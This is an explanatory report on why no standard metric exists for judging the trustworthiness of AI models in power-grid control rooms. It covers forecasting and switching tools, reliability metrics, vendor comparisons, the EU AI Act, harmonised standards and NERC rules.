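# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI in power-grid operations: why no standard metric exists and what a benchmark would need to measure

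## What do learned models do in grid operations, and what would it mean to measure their trustworthiness?

An electricity grid connects power stations, wind farms, solar panels and batteries to the homes and businesses that use their output. Grid companies run the transmission and distribution networks, and each monitors and steers its part from a control room. Many now use learned models there, which are software that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by engineers. These models forecast demand and solar output, flag odd readings, suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines and answer questions about operating procedures. Some work well, but the industry has no agreed way to say how much reliance a particular model deserves for a particular job.

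### Inside a control room

Wires store no energy, so generators have to supply whatever customers draw at the moment they draw it. CAISO's *Resource Performance Expectations Refresher Training* (2026), from the company that runs most of California's grid, calls this a "constant and instantaneous match". Grid companies can see how well supply matches demand from the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the big spinning generators slow slightly and the frequency drops; when supply exceeds demand, it rises. If it drifts far enough, plants disconnect to protect themselves, which can make the imbalance worse. Grid companies therefore pay for reserves, which are plants and batteries ready to change their output at short notice. How much reserve to buy depends on how wrong the forecast might be.

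Even when supply and demand balance, individual lines can overload. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protective equipment may switch it off. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload and switch off. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can turn a local fault into a regional blackout. The main defence is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Throughout the day, control-room software repeatedly simulates the loss of each important line, transformer and generator in turn. Much of the work therefore concerns overloads that would occur only if something else failed.

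When a simulation shows such an overload, someone has to choose a remedial action. One option is redispatch, which means paying one plant to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. Another is to change the grid's layout (its topology) by switching lines or regrouping the connections inside a substation. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with ten connections and two busbars, the metal bars that join them, allows 512 groupings, and two such substations together allow 262,144. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project summary from Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), notes that manual methods become more complex once staff consider two or three switching actions together. The last resort is load shedding, or deliberately cutting customers off.

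*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 storm on the grid of PJM, which covers all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to shed load before the next failure because the risk of cascading outages had grown too high. PJM's tools and procedures suit one possible failure that causes one overload, but that day operators had to handle 16 transmission outages, ten threatening contingencies and several limits at once.

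Several parties share responsibility for such decisions. The grid company is responsible for reliability and chooses its software. The control-room operator on shift monitors the grid and decides on actions. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports at least 30 weeks of training a year for more than 100 operators, engineers and other staff, and a simulator with 18 operator consoles. Vendors build many of the models and often know far more about them than the buyer does. Regulators oversee the companies under legal duties that differ from country to country, and may not know where the models are used. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations.

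### What the models do, and which ones are live

The harm a wrong output can do depends on how many checks it goes through before it affects the grid. A demand forecast goes through several programs and people. A recommended switching action may go through one person, and a few outputs take effect without human review.

Forecasting is the most established use of learned models. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes Quartz Solar, a learned model that combines satellite images with weather data, as fully integrated into the control room. It forecasts solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and NESO uses the forecasts to help decide how much reserve to hold. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT runs two tools that forecast from two hours to a week ahead, one for the charge left in batteries and one for large customers that can vary their consumption.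 ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the tools average the results of seven kinds of model and add a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

Anomaly detection, the search for readings that do not fit the usual pattern, has a more mixed record. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers. In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a tool to catch bad input data behind strange market prices. Such errors had sometimes gone unnoticed for more than six months. PJM gave up on an experiment with a model that flagged unusual demand at individual points on the network. Staff could follow a storm across the territory by the anomalies it caused, but Walter and colleagues report that the display gave no guidance on what to do.

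Security assessment applies the N-1 check to the present grid or a forecast one. A full physical calculation for every possible failure takes time, and a learned model can estimate the results much faster. ERCOT says the computing burden forces it to limit its real-time studies, but it lists learned models for this task only as a potential use. Assessment can also be made faster without learning. IT Brief UK describes ReFlow, a system at the Dutch grid company TenneT, as launching many network calculations in parallel, a description that would also fit conventional physics software.

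TenneT also has GridOptions, one of the few tools in live use that recommend remedial actions. It proposes switching actions to prevent overloads within the next 24 hours and gives control-room operators several options, with evidence for and against each. *GridOptions Tool*, a 2024 paper on the first version, lists lower redispatch costs, quicker responses, and more room for maintenance and new customers as hoped-for gains. The tool's core is an optimisation search, so the term "learned model" fits it only loosely. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* points out that such tools only assist, with advice passing one way from software to person.

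Other companies are at earlier stages. NESO reviewed switching-optimisation products and found none that handles heat limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. It also found only a handful of transmission companies in the early stages of adding machine learning. PJM's researchers developed a machine-learning method that generates alternative load-shedding plans for cases like the 2022 storm. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded in internal discussions that a person would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out.

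Switzerland has gone further, at least for balancing. Swissgrid (2026), the national transmission company, describes a tool called the Optimizer that works out how much control energy (reserve power that corrects an imbalance) the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them fully automatically. Operators regularly check the results. By contrast, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company is not talking about autonomous operation.

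Language-model assistants are hard to place on this scale, since the same chatbot can look up a page in a manual or suggest what to do about an overload. The most prominent example is Genie, which the vendor OATI built to help CAISO staff review requests to take equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes staff still testing Genie's four components one at a time in July 2025. During the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan stressed in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions would remain advisory. By mid-2026 Genie was in production. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers still make the final decisions.

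Khuhro is an executive at OATI. The published results concern speed and convenience, and none includes the share of dangerous requests that the assistant failed to flag. CAISO itself started by measuring success by time saved, and even to calculate that, it first had to find out how long a review took without the tool.

Elsewhere, the assistants are mostly trials. PJM tested a chatbot that searches its public manuals and tariff, and judged it imperfect but promising. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant being researched at a US national laboratory that would link a language model to grid simulations and help control rooms handle up to 1,000 alarms an hour. One of its design questions is whether a chatbot could be "trustworthy enough to be helpful to control room operators", but the slide gives no threshold.

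### Trust, trustworthiness and the words for measuring them

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model. Trustworthiness is how justified that reliance is for a stated task under stated conditions. People often mistakenly use the words interchangeably, but either can exist without the other.

Operators can keep trusting a model after it stops being trustworthy. For example, if a demand forecast had been accurate for years before March 2020, shift staff might have stopped double-checking it. After pandemic restrictions began, the weekday peak on PJM's grid fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May. A model trained only on the earlier pattern would no longer have been trustworthy, but staff used to relying on it would not have stopped immediately.

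In the reverse case, suppose a company runs a switching adviser for a year in shadow operation, on live data but with no influence on the grid. Every suggestion passes a full physical check and beats what the staff did, but they ignore the adviser because it never shows its reasons. ERCOT describes this kind of hesitation among power-system experts faced with models whose workings they cannot follow. A survey of the staff would give the adviser a low mark because it would measure their trust rather than the adviser's trustworthiness.

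A model can also be accurate without being trustworthy. PJM tested a model for forecasting its power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and it performed exceptionally well on some connections. Walter and colleagues report that PJM still ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. That decision seems right, because a model that forecasts well today may be wrong by next summer, and PJM had no staff assigned to check it.

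Trustworthiness must also be judged separately for each use of a model. A solar forecast may be good enough for buying reserves but nowhere near good enough for deciding which customers to disconnect. The company therefore needs to state an operating domain: the grid states, data quality and uses for which it has tested and approved the model.

Four further words cause confusion. A *metric* is a rule that turns results into a number. For forecasts a common one is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss with its sign ignored:

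MAE = (|forecast₁ − actual₁| + … + |forecastₙ − actualₙ|) / n

Ten forecasts that each miss by 100 megawatts have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 100 megawatts. Nine perfect forecasts and one that misses by 1,000 megawatts have the same MAE, but only the 1,000-megawatt miss might leave a control room short of reserve. Whether a forecast counts as good therefore depends on the metric, and sources describe the improvement in NESO's solar forecast differently. The Energy Networks Association's project record reports that the model met NESO's target of cutting MAE by 20%. Open Climate Fix, the model's developer, says in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that it halved *large* errors and is 2.8 times more accurate than the earlier tools. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) omits "large" and says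 that the model halved forecasting errors. The developer's figures may all be correct, but nobody could use them to compare this model with a rival's.

A *benchmark* fixes the data, tasks, metrics and rules so that different models face the same test and can be compared. A *standard* is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods. It may set a passing score or only require a company to have a procedure. A *certificate* is a statement by an authorised body that a particular person, product or organisation met a standard at a particular time. Control-room operators on North America's high-voltage grid must pass an exam to get a certificate, but there is no equivalent exam for the software that advises them.

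### What grids already measure

None of this means that grid companies are careless about numbers. They have measured reliability for decades, and their main measures are well settled.

The best-known reliability measure is the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), which is the total number of minutes customers spent without power in a year, divided by the number of customers served. If a storm cuts off 10,000 of a company's million customers for two hours, it adds 1.2 minutes to that year's SAIDI. Another measure, energy not supplied, is the amount of electricity that outages kept from customers. If a town that draws 50 megawatts loses power for three hours, it adds 150 megawatt-hours.

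Frequency control has measures of its own. In North America each balancing area, the territory in which one company matches supply to demand, computes its area control error:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the number of megawatts that the area should contribute for each hertz of deviation, and the full formula also corrects for meter error. A compliance score called CPS1 multiplies the area control error by the frequency deviation each minute and averages the product over twelve months. An area scores badly if its imbalances tend to push the frequency further from the target, and it must score at least 100%.

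A company that installed a model and watched these figures would learn very little about the model. Most of the minutes in SAIDI come from faults on local distribution lines, where trees and weather matter far more than any forecast in a transmission control room. The N-1 margin keeps many mistakes from affecting customers, so reliability can look good in a year when the model performed poorly. A good outcome may also mean either that the model's advice was right or that the control-room operator ignored bad advice. CPS1 responds to forecast errors more directly, but it also reflects plant failures, reserve purchases and automatic controls.

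More fundamentally, a model's contribution can't be measured directly, because a real grid runs each hour only once and no one can observe how that hour would have gone without the model. Open Climate Fix's figure of at least £30 million a year saved by its solar forecast is a reasonable estimate, but it was calculated from the reduction in forecast errors rather than measured.

Researchers can use a simulator to replay an identical day on the grid with a different learned model, with corrupted inputs or with no model at all. The simulator they use most for this is Grid2Op, an open-source program that came out of the French transmission company RTE and served as the platform for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. It runs through a scenario of changing demand and generation, usually in five-minute steps. At each step the model receives the state of the grid, including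 how heavily each line is loaded, and may switch lines, regroup substation connections or change generation. Grid2Op then computes the new power flows. It disconnects a line that stays overloaded for several steps, which shifts power to other lines, and ends the run if the grid can no longer serve its customers. The simulation is less realistic than live operations because the scenarios are largely synthetic, the physics is simplified, and in the standard set-up no human reviews the model's actions before they take effect.

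## Why do grid companies, vendors and regulators have no common measure?

Researchers can use a simulator such as Grid2Op to run two models through the same difficult day and see which one keeps the grid working. A grid company choosing between two commercial products usually has no comparable test. Some of the reasons are habits and commercial interests, which the industry could change, but others come from the grids themselves and will remain whatever the industry agrees.

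### What each party wants to know

Suppose a demand forecast is 900 megawatts too low for four hours on a hot evening. The control room calls up its reserves and nobody loses power, but each party involved has a different question about the error.

The vendor wants to know whether its product still meets the contract. It probably does, because those four hours add only 5 megawatts to the average error for a 30-day month. To judge the risk on its own network, the grid company needs to know how much reserve it had left and which lines would have overloaded if a power station had failed at the same time. The control-room operator needed a warning much earlier, perhaps at three in the afternoon, that the day's forecast was less reliable than usual, while there was still time to start another plant. Last month's average error is little help with that decision. A regulator may ask months later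 who approved the model and whether the company followed its own procedures. Customers mostly want a steady supply and a low bill, so for them the evening went well, apart from the cost of the reserves.

People inside a single company can disagree just as much. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory for utilities considering AI, describes a large utility whose executives told staff to use AI to optimise planned outages at its power plants. Plant managers took this to mean smoother planning, engineers better work orders, and the finance department lower costs. The team eventually split the instruction into four projects.

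Lists of what makes AI dependable differ too. Knuckey's opinion column *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (2026) sets out four requirements, drawn from talks with technology companies including the software firm GlobalLogic. The same question must always get the same answer, answers must rest on structured knowledge of the field, the software must admit when it does not know, and staff must be able to trace its reasoning. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) says tests should cover fairness, privacy, robustness, security, explainability and compatibility with other software. Utility Dive reports that New York's regulators worry about invented answers, bias, poor transparency, privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and brittleness. Only the ability to see how the software reached its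 output appears on all three lists. The identical answers Knuckey requires would not show that a model is accurate, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

Still, disagreement about words is probably the easiest obstacle to remove. The utility in the Idaho workbook resolved it with a structured planning exercise. Grid companies, vendors and regulators could likewise keep their separate questions and agree on a measure for each. It would be harder to ensure that a given score means the same thing for two different models or on two different grids.

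### Different tasks and different grids

AI tools for grid operations produce different kinds of output, so their mistakes have no common unit. A forecaster's error is measured in megawatts. An anomaly detector can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and tuning it to reduce one usually increases the other. A switching adviser may suggest an action that is safe but worse than what the control-room operator would have done without it. A language-model assistant may write an accurate summary that leaves out the only important warning.

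The consequences of an error vary at least as much. A company pays for reserve it did not need if its demand forecast is 200 megawatts too high and may run short if the forecast is 200 megawatts too low, yet an average that ignores the sign counts both errors the same. Jones and colleagues sort uses of AI into four levels by what would happen if the system failed, from some lost efficiency at the lowest level to a failure that could set off cascading outages at the highest. Converting every error into money would give a common unit, but a company would first have to put a price on a blackout that has never happened, and two companies would probably choose different prices.

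These differences rule out a single number for all models, but demand forecasters could still share one measure, and forecasting is where a common measure would be most useful today. In a survey by Cremer and colleagues, 48% of respondents said that machine learning was already used to forecast demand and local generation. Between 5% and 9% said the same of each other use on the list, including risk assessment, grid monitoring and emergencies. Few tools that advise on switching are in use, so there is not much to compare yet.

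Even two forecasters that do the same job are hard to compare if they work on different grids. An average error of 2% is 800 megawatts on a grid with 40,000 megawatts of demand, and 80 megawatts on an island grid with 4,000. If the large grid holds 2,500 megawatts in reserve and the island holds only 60, the island's error is more dangerous because it exceeds the reserve.

Some grids are also easier to forecast than others. Demand from factories that run around the clock hardly changes from week to week, while a region full of rooftop solar panels can look completely different when clouds arrive. One partial remedy is to compare each model with a simple method on the same grid, such as copying the demand from the same hour a week earlier:

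skill = 1 − (model's average error / simple method's average error)

Suppose a model has an average error of 2% on a steady grid, where the simple method's error is 2.5%. Its skill score is 0.2. Another model has an error of 4% on a volatile grid, where the simple method's error is 10%, so its skill score is 0.6. The second model has the larger error but improves more on the simple method. The control room on the volatile grid still has to cover a 4% error, though, so the skill score makes the models easier to compare but doesn't measure the risk either company runs.

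The problem is worse for switching advisers. A typical adviser is trained on the substations and lines of one network and can recommend actions only on that equipment, so another company usually cannot run the same model until the vendor retrains it. The second company can learn from the first company's results only that the vendor's method worked once, on a different problem.

### Confidential data, rare events and changing models

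The obvious way to compare models fairly is to test them on the same data, but grid companies guard detailed network data. A map of the most critical lines would help a saboteur, and records of individual plants and customers can be commercially sensitive.

Cremer and colleagues' survey of about 110 people who use or develop machine learning for grid operations gives an idea of how strong this reluctance is. Of the respondents, 52% worked for system operators and utilities, 22% for vendors and 26% in academia. Only 30% would support joint development by sharing data, and half of those would require anonymisation, which leaves about 15% who would share data as it stands. The share among grid companies alone could well be lower, since academics have fewer such secrets to protect. Willingness to share would not be enough, because 65% of respondents named low-quality data sets, or missing links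 between data sources, as a barrier.

Anonymising works reasonably well for total demand, which many companies already publish. It works badly for a model that relieves overloads, because the model has to work with the layout of the network itself. Companies could instead keep their data and have vendors bring the models to them. Cremer and colleagues also favour shared test facilities, where several system operators split the cost. Comparison is therefore possible despite confidentiality, though it is difficult to do openly. The larger problem is that a company that has run a good private test has little reason to publish the result.

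Days when a bad recommendation could black out a city are also rare, and a model can run for years without encountering one. Developers fill the gap with invented cases. An executive at the equipment maker Hitachi Energy told Knuckey that the company generates artificial snowy scenes to train software for inspecting power lines from drones, instead of waiting for a winter storm. This is a sensible way to train a model, but if two vendors each test on storms they invented themselves, nobody can compare their scores. A shared set of invented emergencies would solve this, although engineers would then have to decide whether those emergencies resemble real ones.

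Even a fair comparison goes out of date, because a score applies to only one version of a model. Conventional software generally behaves the same way until someone changes the code, but a learned model may respond differently once its developers retrain it on newer data. Cremer and colleagues expect grid companies to retrain models in response to user feedback, and they treat this as a reason to send a finished product back for more testing.

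Repeating an old test can also be difficult. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026), which covers AI systems in general, attributes this to models that may answer the same input differently, and to the data, configurations and policies around them. To repeat last year's test of an assistant, a grid company would need to have kept a record of all of these. This is tedious but feasible, at least for software the company runs itself. If the assistant depends on a vendor's model over the internet, the old version may no longer exist.

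### Two vendors, two figures

Suppose a grid company with a steady demand of 10,000 megawatts wants to buy the better of two day-ahead demand forecasts. Vendor A advertises an average error of 2%. Vendor B provides a range with each forecast and advertises 95% interval coverage, which means that actual demand fell inside the range 95% of the time.

A's figure works out to an average miss of 200 megawatts. The buyer can't estimate B's average miss without knowing how wide its ranges are, because a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. If B's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each range extends equally far above and below the forecast, the average miss is about 0.41 times the distance from the forecast to the edge of the range. The table shows two versions of B that would both achieve the advertised 95%.

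| Product | Advertised figure | Average miss | Range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% average error | 200 MW | not stated |
| B with narrow ranges | 95% coverage | about 100 MW | ±250 MW |
| B with wide ranges | 95% coverage | about 610 MW | ±1,500 MW |

B's average miss could thus be half of A's or three times as large. A's product could also be worse because it gives no range, or a misleading one, which would leave the company guessing how much reserve to buy.

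The buyer could ask both vendors for both figures, but this would be of limited help. A may have calculated its 2% as a share of the yearly peak instead of the demand at the time. On a grid that averages 10,000 megawatts and peaks at 16,000, that would make the average miss 320 megawatts. A may also have tested next-hour forecasts, which are much easier than next-day ones, or picked a mild year. B's 5% of failures amount to 438 hours a year, which may do little harm on spring nights but could leave the company repeatedly short of power on the hottest evenings.

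Vendors have an incentive to advertise their most flattering figures. Even honest figures may not be comparable, because they may measure different things. OATI's speed figures for Genie, for instance, describe a real benefit but don't help a buyer who is worried about safety.

A buyer can compare the two products by giving both vendors the same historical data, holding back a year that neither has seen, and calculating the same figures for both. That takes skilled staff and several months, and the result applies only to one grid and one version of each product, so the next buyer will probably have to start again.

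### What surveys and regulators have found

Many grid companies may not have the staff for such a test. According to Cremer and colleagues, about 40% of operators had experts in AI or machine learning in 2024, and about 30% had an internal group. Half of the respondents described scattered interest across departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. This lack of coordination within companies may help explain why companies do not coordinate their trials with each other.

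Other evidence from that time is consistent with the survey. Six system operators, from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas, met in September 2024. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a summary of the meeting, reports that most were still exploring AI and machine learning. AI4Power is a doctoral training project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Its description there attributes slow adoption to planners and operators who are reluctant to use methods they cannot fully understand or trust. The description is the project's case for funding and gives no numbers to support this claim.

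More recent reporting suggests that record-keeping is also a problem. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. If it is even roughly right, most utilities could not tell whether a model had caused an overload, and they would have no reliable records to contribute to an industry-wide comparison.

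Buying AI from a vendor can make this worse. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot analyses EU law using examples from hiring and credit, and observes that the organisation obliged to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A grid company could easily end up in the same position, responsible for the reliability of its network while the vendor holds the training data and test results.

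New York's Public Service Commission has so far only opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, with an order dated 17 September 2026, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. Utility Dive reports that utilities must submit an inventory of every use, along with their policies, procedures and protocols for AI. The order defines AI broadly enough to cover both a demand forecaster and a chatbot that answers billing questions. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and state what type of model they use, for example classical machine learning or generative AI. The 60-day deadline for the first filings fell in mid-November.

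The commission plans to judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". An inventory and procedures do not show how well the models perform, so a utility could have excellent paperwork for a poor forecaster. The inventory is still a necessary first step, because a regulator must know which utilities use learned forecasts before it can ask them all for the same error figures.

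### Would ordinary acceptance tests be enough?

One can reasonably argue that the industry does not need a common measure. When a grid company buys a protection relay, the device that tells a circuit breaker to disconnect a faulty line, it checks that the relay reacts to the right faults within an agreed number of milliseconds and does not ask for a trust score. On this view, the company should treat a learned model like any other equipment. It should specify what the model needs to do, test it on the company's own data, run it in shadow operation for a while, and then accept or reject it.

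The Idaho workbook comes close to this approach. Jones and colleagues have each company choose its own measures of success, record how well its present method works, and decide in advance what result would justify moving from a pilot to live use. They also have companies consider how a system might fail, whether by being unavailable, inaccurate or too slow, and match the safeguards to the consequences. They say their questions about safeguards are not a compliance checklist, because the right answers depend on the company.

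Testing on the buyer's own grid deals well with several of the problems above, because the results don't have to apply to any other grid and the data stay with the buyer. It would also have settled the choice between vendors A and B more reliably than any general trust score could have.

Acceptance tests for relays work partly because the industry shares its measures. A millisecond is the same for every manufacturer, and standard test methods let a buyer rely on results from another laboratory. Buyers of learned models have far fewer shared measures and test methods. If each grid company designs its own test, a vendor with 20 customers may have to pass 20 different tests, and a small company without AI specialists may accept the vendor's own test.

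A relay also changes little after a company installs it, while a learned model may change several times a year. A single company sees too few emergencies to learn much from its own experience. It could learn from other companies' emergencies only if they all recorded the same things in the same way.

Letting companies rate their own risks has pitfalls too, even with a good guide. In the workbook's risk assessment, a company scores a proposed use from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories of harm, such as safety and loss of service, and adds up the scores. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk, so a use with the worst possible score for both safety and loss of service, and zero for everything else, would be rated low risk with a total of 10. A regulator who received only the rating would miss the problem, though an experienced engineer would notice it.

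As supporters of acceptance tests argue, a single number for every kind of model would be of little use, and each company has to set its own pass mark. But that is no reason for each company to invent its own test. For demand forecasts, companies could agree now on how far ahead to forecast, what to divide the error by, which simple method to compare with, and whether to publish the width of the forecast ranges along with their coverage, even if they still disagreed about how much error is acceptable. A shared test will be harder to design for switching advisers and language-model assistants, because few companies use them and there is less agreement on what counts as a mistake.

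## What do laws and standards require, and do they set numbers?

A law or standard from outside the industry could also prescribe a common measure. Grid companies already work to numerical targets with legal force. Under EU rules, continental Europe's frequency should be more than 0.05 hertz from its target for no more than 15,000 minutes a year, or about 3% of the time. Balancing areas in North America must score at least 100% on CPS1. These targets apply to the grid, but for the learned models that help run it, laws and standards mostly require suitable procedures and leave the company or vendor to judge what performance is good enough.

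### Which grid models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. This is usually the vendor, but a grid company that builds a model for its own control room is also a provider. Companies that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

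Almost everything therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Systems meant solely for efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation have no safety function.

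This gives vendors some room to choose how they describe a product. A vendor could present the same switching adviser as a tool for preventing overloads or for cutting redispatch costs, and the second description makes it look much less like a safety component. The second half of the definition limits this, because a model whose failure endangers people qualifies however the vendor describes it, but someone then has to show that the danger comes from the model.

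The European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026, narrow the category further. To be high-risk, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The company using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and unregulated at another. The vendor might not know which applies, because a company need not disclose its status and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract.

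The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity:

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Finding anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and takes no action itself |
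| Forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
| Guarding a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |

The first two rows describe nearly the same product. An anomaly detector in a control room normally both supports decisions about stability and has a person checking its output, so a vendor could reasonably cite either example.

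The reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission correctly points out that a false warning does not create an outage, but a missed warning may be more dangerous, because staff who rely on the system may stop looking for problems it fails to report. For imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts that a malfunction can affect grid stability but still leaves them out because the link to harm is indirect. Nearly all the harm a forecast can do is indirect, because it comes from people using the forecast to decide which reserves to buy and which plants to start.

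If the final guidelines keep these examples, the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to demand forecasting, the most common use of learned models on grids. The European Commission describes its examples as neither exhaustive nor fixed.

### What a high-risk model has to achieve

Article 15 is the central provision on performance for the models that do qualify. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. *Recital 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties that level to the system's intended purpose, but neither passage contains a figure.

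The article does require providers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This would help a buyer less than it seems to, because Vendors A and B would both comply by stating their 2% average error and 95% interval coverage.

Article 15 also tells the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the gap between the law's terms and the concepts machine-learning researchers use, partly to inform the Commission's work. The gap matters because an engineer cannot test for "consistent" performance until someone decides how much variation is too much.

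Article 14 concerns human oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the text on activeMind.legal, they must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

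A safe state is harder to define for a grid than for a factory robot, which can usually stand still. If an operator stops a tool that automatically balances supply and demand, the imbalance remains, and a person or another system has to correct it within minutes. A useful requirement would therefore specify how quickly the fallback must take over. Article 14 sets no such time limit and includes no test of whether operators notice bad advice.

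The provider of a grid model also checks its own compliance. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include hiring, law enforcement and infrastructure, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. Authorities can investigate the model after it is on the market, but the Act does not require an independent test before the first grid company installs it.

### Standards that are still missing

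Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the details that the AI Act leaves out. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The harmonised standards are long overdue. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was available. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it took legal effect.

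EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its arrangements for governance, documentation and control over a product's life. It applies to every sector and changes very little about measurement, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". A vendor could meet the standard in full and still sell a demand forecaster that is less accurate than using last week's demand as the forecast.

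The most relevant draft is prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes its content as "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across all sectors, together with a way to adapt them to a particular field. If the final text keeps this approach, the electricity industry will have to supply its own metrics and limits.

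The official listings are inconsistent even about the draft's subject. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, has a title about accuracy and robustness but a summary about transparency. *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists transparency as the second part of the series and includes no part on accuracy. The committee may have reorganised the series, or one of the listings may be out of date.

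The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date for electricity and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027, citing the missing standards as one reason. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before then may keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Whether routine retraining counts as a significant change will therefore matter a great deal. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply.

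### Rules for grids in the United States

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the companies that own, run and use the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves these standards and can enforce them with fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. The standards affect software vendors only through their customers.

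Several of these standards affect learned models without distinguishing them from other software. TOP-001 requires transmission companies to assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. A company that used a learned model to speed up the assessment would still have to meet that interval and would remain responsible for the result.

TOP-010 comes closest to a rule about trustworthiness. It requires a company to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments, showing that quality to its operators and dealing with problems. The company chooses the criteria, so one company could require a learned model's estimated line loadings to stay within 2% of a full physical calculation, and another could accept 5%.

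NERC's cybersecurity standards (CIP) require companies to control access to important systems, authorise changes to them and manage the risks of buying from suppliers. They focus on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A program that sends instructions directly to power plants would normally fall within that limit, while a separate program that forecasts next week's demand might not. The standards protect software from tampering but do not measure how good either program's output is, and a forecast can be wrong by thousands of megawatts even if nobody has tampered with the program.

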